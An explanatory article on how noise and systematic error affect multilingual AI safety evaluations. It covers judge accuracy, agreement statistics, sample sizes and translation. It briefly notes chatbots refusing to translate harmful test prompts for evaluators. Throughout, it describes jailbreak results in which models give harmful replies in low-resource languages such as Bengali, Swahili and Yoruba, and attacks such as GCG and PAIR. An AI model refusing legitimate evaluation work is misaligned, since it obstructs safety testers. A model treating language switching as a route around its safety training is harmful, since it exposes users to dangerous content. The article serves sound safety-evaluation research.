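# Whether Noise in AI Safety Evaluations Is Worse in Low-Resource Languages

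## How a safety score is produced and what makes it noisy

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests for help with harmful activities such as violence, fraud and self-harm. A safety evaluation measures how well that training works. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests, judge whether each reply is harmful, and publish the share of harmful replies as a score. Companies, researchers and government institutes use these scores to compare models and to decide whether a defence works.

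Safety scores are noisy even in English because test sets are small, attacks vary in strength, and the models that grade the replies make mistakes. Most testing happens in English, although people talk to these systems in many languages, including low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. A model may be less safe in such a language, but testers may also measure its safety less well there, and nobody can distinguish these two problems from a single published percentage.

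### One request, from prompt to percentage

Deng, Zhang and colleagues ran an early multilingual test in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They collected 315 harmful prompts in English, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's records of red teaming, the practice of trying to draw harmful replies from a model to test it. The Anthropic records are whole conversations, so the researchers kept only the first sentence of each. Native speakers translated every prompt into nine languages, producing parallel prompts (the same requests in ten languages). Other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%.

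Their example is a question about how to self-harm without other people noticing. ChatGPT refused it in English and Chinese but gave unsafe replies in Thai and Swahili. In the full test, Google Translate translated each non-English reply into English, and GPT-4 labelled the English version safe, unsafe or invalid. GPT-4 acted as an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's reply is safe. An invalid reply is gibberish, off-topic or in the wrong language, so it is neither a refusal nor a usable harmful answer. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that draw a harmful reply, is the number of unsafe verdicts divided by the number of replies.

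An English request skips two of these steps because neither the prompt nor the reply needs translating. Deng and colleagues accept that translating replies may introduce noise, but argue that safety is easy enough to judge from a rough translation. In a pilot with 15 prompts in 30 languages, GPT-4's labels matched human labels closely. But the human labellers also read the Google translations, so the comparison cannot reveal harm that was lost when the replies were translated into English.

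A safety score also depends on whether invalid replies are counted in the total. Vicuna, an open model without specific safety training, gave unsafe replies to 57% of the English prompts and 23% of the Bengali ones, which makes it look safer in Bengali. But 75% of its Bengali replies were invalid, against 5% in English. Excluding invalid replies, the same verdicts give unsafe rates of 60% in English and 93% in Bengali, which makes it look less safe in Bengali.

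Government institutes now run tests of this kind jointly. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested models in ten languages and had both an LLM judge and human annotators grade the replies. One question they set out to answer was whether the LLM judge is reliable.

### Three stages at which errors enter

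In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper from a machine learning conference, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) divide safety testing into three stages: datasets, attack algorithms and evaluation. They argue that each stage adds enough noise and bias to make some comparisons between attacks or defences meaningless.

Commonly used datasets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, so few that chance alone can move a score by several percentage points. Researchers often test on a subset, sometimes only 40 or 50 prompts, and do not always document how they picked it. The prompts tend to be short, repetitive and in English. Some are not clearly harmful, such as questions about drugs that are legal in only some countries.

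The attack stage concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give a harmful reply it was trained to refuse. Beyer and colleagues reran GCG, an attack that automatically searches for text to add to a request, while varying details that papers rarely report. Against one Llama model, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the formatting template, the model's numerical precision and the filter on permitted characters. Against an older Llama model, mishandling one invisible space character cut the rate from 91% to 63%.

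Researchers use different judges at the evaluation stage. Some prompt a general model such as GPT-4, while others use a guard model trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. This choice alone can change the result considerably. A judge's mistakes also matter more when an attack gets many tries. PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites the request for another, may make 60 attempts per prompt. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, about 45% of prompts will have at least one recorded "success" even if the model never gives a harmful reply.

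Almost all of this evidence comes from English. Beyer and colleagues discuss other languages in one paragraph. They write that building a good dataset requires authors who speak its languages. Judge models mostly learn from English data, and researchers mostly check them on it. Checking replies by hand becomes impractical as the number of languages grows, and models differ in which languages they were trained on, which further complicates comparison. They are "not sure how to best address these problems" and suggest experiments on how well results carry over to languages outside a model's safety training.

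A literature survey supports the remark about judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 that mention LLM judges in the title or abstract. Only 33 of them used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, and four of those 33 dealt with safety or toxicity. The search would have missed papers that check a judge in several languages without mentioning it in the abstract, so the true number is probably larger, but still small.

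### Noise and systematic error

Beyer and colleagues often discuss noise and bias together, but the two need different remedies. Noise is variation in a score that does not reflect the model's true behaviour and would change if someone repeated the test. Bias is systematic error, which pushes the score in one direction and does not shrink as testers add prompts.

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of all the harmful requests that people might send it in Swahili. One team writes 300 prompts and records 9%, while another writes 300 different prompts and records 12%. The difference is noise, and with several thousand prompts each, both teams would record close to 10%. Now suppose both teams use a judge that reads Swahili badly and misses half of the harmful replies. Their scores will scatter around 5%. With 30,000 prompts each, both would record almost exactly 5%, which is half the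 true rate.

Whether an error counts as systematic or as noise can depend on which part of the test is repeated. Suppose a single translator puts all 300 prompts into stiff, formal Swahili, and the model refuses formal requests more readily. Rerunning the test would reproduce the error exactly, but using a second translator would change it. The error is therefore noise when scores from several translations are compared, but usually there is only one translation, and in that single score the error is systematic.

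Systematic error can exaggerate the difference between two models. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 OpenAI study that compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. According to the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of them and Claude 78.9%, a difference that chance would produce about four times in a thousand. Human graders put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The judge had scored both models too low, Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by 4.5. Using more prompts would have made the false gap look more certain. The same thing can happen between two languages if a judge is harsher or more lenient in one of them.

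### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it passes. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) favours these two measures over plain accuracy because neither depends on how common harmful replies are. When 95% of replies are harmless, a judge that calls every reply safe is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

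The pair also determines how far the measured rate strays from the true one:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful in both English and another language. In English, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so the measured rate is 10.8%. In the other language, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%, so the measured rate is 15%. A reader would conclude that the model is less safe in the second language, although the judge misses more harmful replies there. The measured rate is too high because the judge wrongly flags more harmless replies than it misses harmful ones.

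Judge errors also shrink the measured difference between two models. Under the same formula, it equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.88 for English and 0.50 for the other language, so a true 10-point difference appears as 8.8 points in English and 5 points in the other language. Random variation in the sample does not shrink in proportion, so a weaker judge makes it harder to tell models apart even with the same number of prompts.

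Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest J, or equivalently the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. This is sound advice for ranking models, provided the judge errs at the same rate on all of them, but it is less helpful for comparing languages. In one of their cases, where 8.3% of replies were truly harmful, the judge with the higher J flagged 19.6% as harmful and the judge with the lower J flagged 11.6%. An overestimate of that size cancels out in a comparison between two languages only if the judge errs equally in both, and it is uncertain whether it does.

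### Agreement, and why 95% can mean nothing

Measuring sensitivity requires replies with known correct labels, and for many languages those are scarce. Researchers often measure agreement instead. They may compare a judge with a human, or different judges on the same reply (cross-judge agreement), or one judge with itself on the same content in several languages or wordings (self-consistency). Raw agreement is the share of items that receive the same label. Chance-corrected agreement allows for the matches that would occur anyway. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is

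κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement one would expect if each judge kept its own proportion of "safe" and "unsafe" labels but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels.

Suppose two judges grade 1,000 replies, and nearly all the labels are "safe":

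| | Judge B: safe | Judge B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: safe | 949 | 25 | 974 |
| Judge A: unsafe | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Total | 974 | 26 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 950 replies, so Po is 0.950. By chance, both would label a reply "safe" with probability 0.974 × 0.974 and "unsafe" with probability 0.026 × 0.026, which makes Pe 0.949. Kappa is about 0.01. If the judges had agreed equally often on a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe labels, Pe would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.90.

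Statisticians have known this effect for decades as a paradox of kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that it affects all kappa-like measures. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives a table with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05. The effect also occurs in practice. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people rated 57 clinical trials, and their agreement on one feature was 84% with a kappa of 0.04.

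Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers should instead use Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays close to raw agreement when labels are lopsided. That seems wrong for safety testing, where the purpose is to find harmful replies. In the table above, AC1 would be about 0.95, yet both judges flagged only one of the 51 replies that at least one of them flagged. The low kappa reflects this disagreement better. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe an older proposal to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. For these two judges, that gives 4% on "unsafe" and 97% on "safe".

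Lopsided labels are common in multilingual work. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges grade the same replies in six languages. On questions seeking advice in fields such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Another judge gave every reply the same label, which leaves alpha undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both percent agreement and alpha, and treat a judge as consistent only where both are high.

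Kappa has a further drawback for anyone comparing languages. Take one judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% everywhere, and compare it with perfect human labels:

| Truly harmful replies | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 |
| 15% | 94.3% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 |

If a model gives harmful replies 2% of the time in English and 15% of the time in Bengali, this judge's kappa will be twice as high in Bengali. So a high kappa in a low-resource language does not by itself show that the judge classifies replies as accurately in that language as in English. Readers also need to know how many of the replies were harmful or, better, the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

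### What "low-resource" means

There is no agreed definition of a "low-resource" language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found that researchers apply the term based on a language's political and economic circumstances, the number of speakers and experts, the available data and tools, or how much say the community has in what gets built. Data is the most common criterion, but researchers differ on which data they mean.

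Several safety studies classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Their low-resource group includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while Hindi counts as medium. The share is a rough measure because Common Crawl determines the main language of each HTML page with an automatic detector that can identify 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

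*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes by two kinds of resource: unlabelled text, measured by Wikipedia pages, and labelled datasets in two large catalogues. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages with almost no data of either kind. Swahili and Zulu are in class 2. Bengali is in class 3 with Indonesian, which Deng and colleagues count as medium-resource. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore rest on Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers and a strong web presence, and be weak evidence about a language in class 0 or 1.

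*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) makes a distinction that is more useful for tracing errors. It separates data scarcity (little text to train on) from evaluation scarcity (few tests made for the language) and institutional scarcity (few research groups, annotators and community members who could build the tests). Bengali is short of data by the web measure but has its own safety benchmarks. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review focus on low-resource languages.

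These shortages may cause different errors. Too little training text plausibly weakens the model under test, the judge, and the translation software. Researchers who lack purpose-made tests have to use translated English prompts. When there are few annotators, both kinds of error are less likely to be noticed.

### Competing explanations

One hypothesis is that every source of error is larger in languages with fewer resources, because the translator, the tested model and the judge are often all language technologies that learned from the same small supply of text, and fewer people are available to catch their mistakes. The difficulties that Beyer and colleagues list give reason to expect this, but they are not measurements of it.

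Alternatively, only some sources of noise may be worse in low-resource languages. A set of 315 parallel prompts is as large in Swahili as in English, so the noise from having few prompts need not depend much on the language. Judges may now work well in the larger low-resource languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and human annotators in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. The extra noise would then be limited to particular areas, such as translation or the smallest languages.

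On a third view, the apparent difference comes largely from how people build the tests. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared task on detecting hate speech in English, Assamese, Bengali and Bodo, a language of north-east India with the fewest resources of the four. The best system scored higher on Bodo (0.85 on F1, a common accuracy measure) than on English (0.81). The organisers attribute this partly to the Bodo dataset, which was the easiest of the four and had higher agreement between human annotators than the English one (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.633 against 0.366). Detecting hate speech is a different task from grading a chatbot's replies, and easy items raise any system's score. Still, the result shows that how a dataset is built can affect scores more than how many resources the language has. If this is usually true, the gap in noise between English and other languages should narrow once researchers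 give both the same number of prompts, equally natural wording and an equally well-checked judge.

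## How many test prompts a score in each language rests on

The noise from using a limited number of prompts is the easiest error in a safety score to calculate. It depends on the number of prompts and how often the model fails, and both can vary by language.

### The margin of error on one score

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to a share p of all harmful requests, and testers send it n independent ones. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

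standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Testers do not know p, so they use the measured rate instead. The measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, for which the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which 75 or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper end is the rate at which 75 or fewer would. For k successes in n prompts, both ends are quantiles of the beta distribution:

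lower end = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper end = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

In the example, the attack has a measured success rate of 50%, but the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so the true rate might be close to either end of that range.

The simpler formula gives almost the same answer here, but it fails when harmful replies are rare. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had 100 English prompts translated into seven African languages for *TukaBench*, a jailbreak benchmark. GPT-5.2 gave no harmful replies in Swahili. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved the model safe. But a model that gives harmful replies to 2% of requests would still give none on 100 prompts about 13% of the time.

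Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters by simulating test sets with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over rates from 0 to 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval, a different approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval. They consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary, although for a safety score an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow. For the Swahili result, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%.

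### Why equal test sets can still give unequal noise

None of these formulas has a term for language, so sampling noise is the same in Swahili and English if the failure rates and the number of independent prompts are equal. Sampling noise is therefore not inherently worse in low-resource languages.

In practice the failure rates are seldom equal, and the rate affects the noise. The table gives the margin on either side of the measured rate, in percentage points:

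| Prompts | 5% harmful | 20% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 | ±7.8 | ±9.8 |
| 300 | ±2.5 | ±4.5 | ±5.7 |
| 1,500 | ±1.1 | ±2.0 | ±2.5 |

For the same number of prompts, the confidence interval is about 1.8 times as wide at a failure rate of 20% as at 5%. A model that fails more often in a low-resource language will therefore have a noisier score there, even if the measurement is equally good.

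In an extreme case from the tests by Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT gave 2 unsafe replies to 315 prompts in English (0.6%) and 89 to the same prompts in Bengali (28%). The Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.1% to 2.3% in English and about 23% to 34% in Bengali, roughly five times as wide. But the English score is far less certain relative to its size. Although the Bengali rate is nominally 45 times the English one, the English interval alone is compatible with anything from 12 times to several hundred. Ratios are therefore unreliable when the English rate is very low. Whether the noise is "worse" in Bengali depends on whether the reader wants a difference in percentage points or a ratio.

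The number of usable prompts can also differ between languages. Testers may discard poorly translated prompts, and the model may give off-topic replies to others. If testers leave out invalid replies, Vicuna's Bengali score in the same study is based on 80 replies and its English score on 299. If the failure rate were the same in both languages, the Bengali confidence interval would be 1.9 times as wide as the English one.

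Newer models lose fewer prompts this way. Akinode and colleagues count similar replies as "deflected". On their 543 harmful prompts, models deflected an average of 6% in English and 20% in six African languages. Dropping those replies would leave about 510 prompts in English and 434 in the African languages, which would make the interval only 8% wider in the African languages than in English. But Claude Sonnet 5 deflected 57% of one set of 343 prompts in isiXhosa and 9% in English, so dropping those replies would make the isiXhosa interval about 45% wider than the English one if the measured rates were equal. The remaining prompts are also no longer a random sample, because they are the ones the model managed to engage with. This introduces a systematic error that no interval accounts for.

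### How large the test sets are

Among the common English test sets that Beyer and colleagues list, JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, StrongREJECT 313, HarmBench 400 and AdvBench 520.

MultiJail, the set of 315 prompts that Deng and colleagues translated, is about as large as a typical English set, and researchers still use it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a training method, uses it as one of two safety benchmarks. Newer multilingual sets often have many more prompts in total. *Minionese* (2026) has 55,440 prompts in 18 languages, from English to Yoruba and Guaraní. It pairs each of 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench with a harmless counterpart and applies four types of linguistic attack in every language. That makes 3,080 prompts per language, but each attack success rate is based on 385 harmful requests.

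*TukaBench* has 986 prompts in most of its languages, and these overlap too. It contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, the same 100 harmful prompts adapted to African settings, 343 new prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English for translation, and the same 343 in a mixture of English and the African language. The 986 prompts include 443 distinct harmful requests.

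For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write test items directly in each language, based on local AI regulations. They kept about 20,000 items for testing guard models, or roughly 1,500 for each of 13 language settings. They also give the sizes of two older translated sets, PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety.

| Test set | Languages | Items per language | Distinct sources |
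|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | 315 | 315 harmful requests |
| *TukaBench* | 8, including English | 986 in most | 443 harmful requests, 100 harmless |
| *Minionese* | 18 | 3,080 | 385 harmful requests |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | about 1,700 | translated |
| XSafety | 10 | about 2,800 | translated |
| *BabelSafe* | 13 settings | about 1,500 | separate in each language |

If the 1,500 items in *BabelSafe* were independent, a 10% failure rate would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. But its harder items build on its easier ones, so there are fewer than 1,500 independent items. Its languages are mostly European, plus Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, and include no African or South Asian language.

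Headline totals can also mislead when they count replies, because that count grows with every model and language tested while the number of distinct requests stays the same. *IndicSafe* (2026), for example, had GPT-4o judge over 60,000 replies in 12 South Asian languages.

The survey by Mustafa and Wu shows more broadly which languages have tests. They searched conference papers, preprints, and government and industry reports, and selected 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general capability, such as answering questions. Low-resource languages are the main focus of 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks.

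Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that collecting original data in low-resource languages is more established in capability testing, which may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. They included the capability benchmarks as methodological reference points, so the nine-out-of-ten figure probably reflects which ones they chose. The figure for safety benchmarks is more informative because they included those whether or not they covered low-resource languages.

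They also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, such as whether native speakers wrote the prompts and whether the harm categories were local. One author scored all 37, and the other independently re-scored 12 of them from prepared summaries. The two gave the same score 51% of the time, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, of 0.43. Kappa was only 0.21 on whether the data were native or translated. They then went back to the papers, changed 18 of the 48 disputed scores and tightened some definitions. Small differences between benchmarks on this scale therefore mean little. The counts of 7 and 9 do not come from the scale, so the low kappa does not directly undermine them.

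Dataset size was not one of the nine qualities, and even a large dataset can have too few examples of what a test measures. AfriHate, a hate-speech collection in the survey, has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, or 5,000 per language on average. In some languages, fewer than 200 items are hate speech. Only those items can be used to measure how much hate speech a classifier misses. If it catches 80% of 200 such items, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, regardless of how many harmless items the dataset has.

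Adding more prompts is expensive. AfriHate took more than 20 institutions to build, and RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, paid professional translators $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Larger test sets are therefore hardest to build for languages with few researchers and annotators.

Researchers check judges on even smaller samples. *IndicSafeEval* calculates each language's kappa from 100 replies. If safe and unsafe labels were about equally common, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.11, so the scores for Marathi (0.81) and Bengali (0.84) are indistinguishable. Zhao and colleagues checked 80 items per language. Akinode and colleagues used five models' replies to each of 50 prompts per language.

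Such samples are especially small for estimating a judge's sensitivity, because only the truly harmful replies count toward it. If 10 of 100 replies are harmful and the judge flags 8 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 44% to 97%. A judge could therefore score 80% on this check and still miss more than half of all harmful replies in that language.

### Why ten translations are not ten prompts

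Translating 300 prompts into ten languages produces 3,000 test items that are not independent of each other. A request that is hard for a model to recognise as harmful in English will often be hard to recognise in Swahili too. If the original 300 happen to include many such requests, all ten scores will be too high.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports two standard errors for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while treating each problem and its translations as one cluster gave 1.62 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 2,500 items gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

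Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Miller's figures imply a ρ of about 0.28. If ρ were 0.3 for 300 harmful prompts, each given in ten languages, the design effect would be 3.7, and the 3,000 items would give only as much precision as about 810 independent ones. An overall failure rate of 10% would then have a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.1.

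The correlation between related problems varies greatly between kinds of test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was about 0.74 between variants of a template but about 0.03 between programming tasks from the same code repository, so grouping mattered much less for the programming tasks.

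Results on mathematics are a poor guide to refusals, but the results of Deng and colleagues indicate that safety failures also cluster on the same prompts across languages. GPT-4 gave an unsafe reply in at least one of nine non-English languages to 27% of their prompts. If failures in the different languages were independent, its rates in the individual languages would imply about 43%. For ChatGPT, the observed figure is 45% and the figure expected under independence is 63%.

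The study's pilot used even fewer prompts, only 15, all of which OpenAI had designed to get past safety training. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones, with each average covering 150 replies to those 15 prompts. In the full test, with 315 prompts and three languages in each group, the rates were 4% and 15%. The rate was still higher in low-resource languages, but both rates were much lower than in the pilot. The most obvious reason is that the pilot relied on 15 unusually difficult prompts, though the full test's greater use of human translation and different choice of languages may account for part of the change.

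Clustering affects the interval for an average over languages, such as a single "low-resource" score, but not the interval for one language, where each prompt appears only once. The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from whole clusters, as Miller does, or to resample whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. A multilingual test would resample each prompt together with all its translations. This works well with 300 prompts, but much less well with 15. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with 10.

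### What parallel prompts gain

When two languages are tested on the same requests, their scores are correlated, which makes an average of the scores less certain but a comparison between them more certain. An unusually difficult set of requests raises both scores, so its effect largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

Suppose testers send a model 300 prompts in English and Swahili, with these results:

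| | English: harmful | English: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili: harmful | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Swahili: safe | 15 | 240 | 255 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The model fails on 15% of the prompts in Swahili and 10% in English, a gap of 5 points. Someone who knew only the two percentages would have to treat them as independent samples:

unpaired standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 2.7 points

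The 95% interval for the gap is then about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the two languages might be equally safe. A paired analysis uses the prompts on which the languages differ. With b = 30 failures only in Swahili and c = 15 only in English:

paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 2.2 points

The interval is now about 0.7 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero. To get the same precision with different prompts in each language, testers would need about 440 per language.

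McNemar's test applies the same idea. It ignores the 255 prompts with the same outcome in both languages and checks whether the other 45 split more unevenly than fair coin flips would. Fair coin flips would produce a split of 30 to 15, or a more lopsided one, 3.6% of the time. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) uses the exact version of this test to compare judges' accuracy in English and other languages.

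Published tables rarely include the counts b and c, but the totals are sometimes enough to draw a conclusion. In Deng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave 3 unsafe replies in English and 20 in Swahili. However much these overlap, McNemar's test gives a p-value of at most 0.05%, so chance in the choice of prompts cannot plausibly explain the gap. GPT-4 gave 16 unsafe replies in Thai, which they classify as a medium-resource language. Even if every prompt that failed in Thai also failed in Swahili, which would give the strongest evidence of a difference, the p-value is 12.5%, so chance could plausibly explain this smaller gap.

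For other comparisons, whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how many of the same prompts both models refused. Beyer and colleagues compared how often OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refused harmless requests, using 250 English prompts. The models answered 232 and 222 of them, and an unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.12. A paired test could give anything from 0.002 to about 0.18, depending on how far the refusals overlapped. Publishing the result for each prompt would take almost no effort and would let readers run the paired test.

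Pairing may help less in low-resource languages, because its benefit depends on how often the same prompts fail in different languages. In Deng and colleagues' test, 5.7% of prompts drew an unsafe reply from GPT-4 in at least one of the three high-resource languages. The figure would be 4.8% if the failures overlapped completely and 10.4% if they were independent, so they mostly coincided. For the three low-resource languages the figure was 22.9%, compared with 12.7% for complete overlap and 27.6% for independence, so each language had many failures that the others did not share. This evidence is weak, because ChatGPT's results show no such contrast and GPT-4's high-resource figure rests on only 18 prompts.

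Pairing also requires translated prompts. The *BabelSafe* items have no counterparts in other languages, so differences between its language scores include the full unpaired noise and any difference in item difficulty. *BabelSafe* trades precision in comparisons for more natural wording and local content. That trade is reasonable for finding out whether a model is safe in Turkish, but the lost precision is a serious drawback for finding out whether it is less safe in Turkish than in German.

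Even with pairing, a test of 300 prompts would detect a gap between true rates of 10% and 15% only about 60% of the time, assuming the same overlap as in the example. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 460 parallel prompts, or about 680 per language without pairing. Both numbers would be higher if the judge makes mistakes.

### Ranking many languages

Multilingual studies usually report scores for many languages, so some scores are likely to differ noticeably by chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and testers use 300 independent prompts per language. The highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 5 points on average. If one language scored near 7.5% and another near 12.5%, a reader could easily attribute the difference to the languages themselves. Parallel prompts reduce this spread but do not remove it.

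Ten languages make 45 pairs. If each pair is tested at the usual 5% level, about two will appear to differ even if none do. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For nine languages compared with English, the threshold would fall to 0.56%. The 5-point gap between Swahili and English in the example, at 3.6%, would no longer count, and a gap of about 6 points would be needed. Detecting a true 5-point gap 80% of the time under this stricter rule would take about 770 parallel prompts. Such corrections are standard, but general statistical software does not work directly with the output of evaluation programs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, is meant to solve that problem with routines that its own description calls decades old.

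The results for GPT-5.2 in *TukaBench* illustrate the difficulty. On the 100 translated JailbreakBench prompts, it gave this many harmful replies:

| Swahili | English | isiXhosa | Amharic | Chichewa | Igbo | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The order of the first seven languages is uninformative, since chance would often produce a spread from 0 to 4 failures. Yoruba stands out, but its difference from English is not statistically significant after correcting for comparisons with seven African languages. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.6% or 3.9%, depending on whether the prompt that failed in English also failed in Yoruba, and the corrected threshold is 0.7%.

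Results from other models make a real difference more plausible. On the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful replies to 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba, a gap too large for any correction to matter. Sampling noise from 100 prompts cannot create a 56-point gap, though it can change the order of languages with similar scores.

Agreement between models is still not the same as a test on new prompts, because all the models received the same 100 requests in the same Yoruba translation. Benchmarks can also be less independent than they appear. *TukaBench* takes some of its prompts from JailbreakBench, *Minionese* takes all of its harmful prompts from AdvBench, and Beyer and colleagues note that those two English sets overlap. Two studies in different languages may therefore share some requests.

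## What translation does to the test prompts

A paired comparison between two languages is fair only if each prompt is the same request in both. That usually depends on translation, because most multilingual test sets start at least partly from English. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu surveyed, only eight consist entirely of material from native speakers. Two are pure translations, two contain only machine-generated text, and the other 25 mix these sources.

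### From an English prompt to a test item

Testers who need an Indonesian version of an English prompt usually begin with machine translation. Ordinary translation software will translate almost anything, but a chatbot may refuse to translate a prompt that asks how to open a credit card with DeShawn's social security number, because the prompt looks like a real harmful request. Mustafa and Wu describe a benchmark whose developers switched to Baidu Translate after ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe text and sometimes altered it. Some open models in *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) tried to answer the prompt instead of translating it, or wrote English when they should have written French.

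For *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. In the two sets that needed repair, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed automatic checks, and repeated attempts fixed all but four. In a pilot, the causes included refusals, broken file formats and missing parts of conversations. A team that dropped such failures would have a smaller test set, and a milder one if the model had refused to translate the most harmful requests. Of the items the researchers later audited, 1.2% were still in English despite passing the checks.

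Testers may then translate the Indonesian text back into English and compare the result with the original. This back-translation check needs no Indonesian speaker, and it catches missing words and reversed meanings. But errors in the second translation also lower the score, and the check misses some faults in the first. A word-for-word translation of an English idiom may be translated back into the same idiom even if no Indonesian reader would understand it, and a stiff, bureaucratic Indonesian sentence may become ordinary English.

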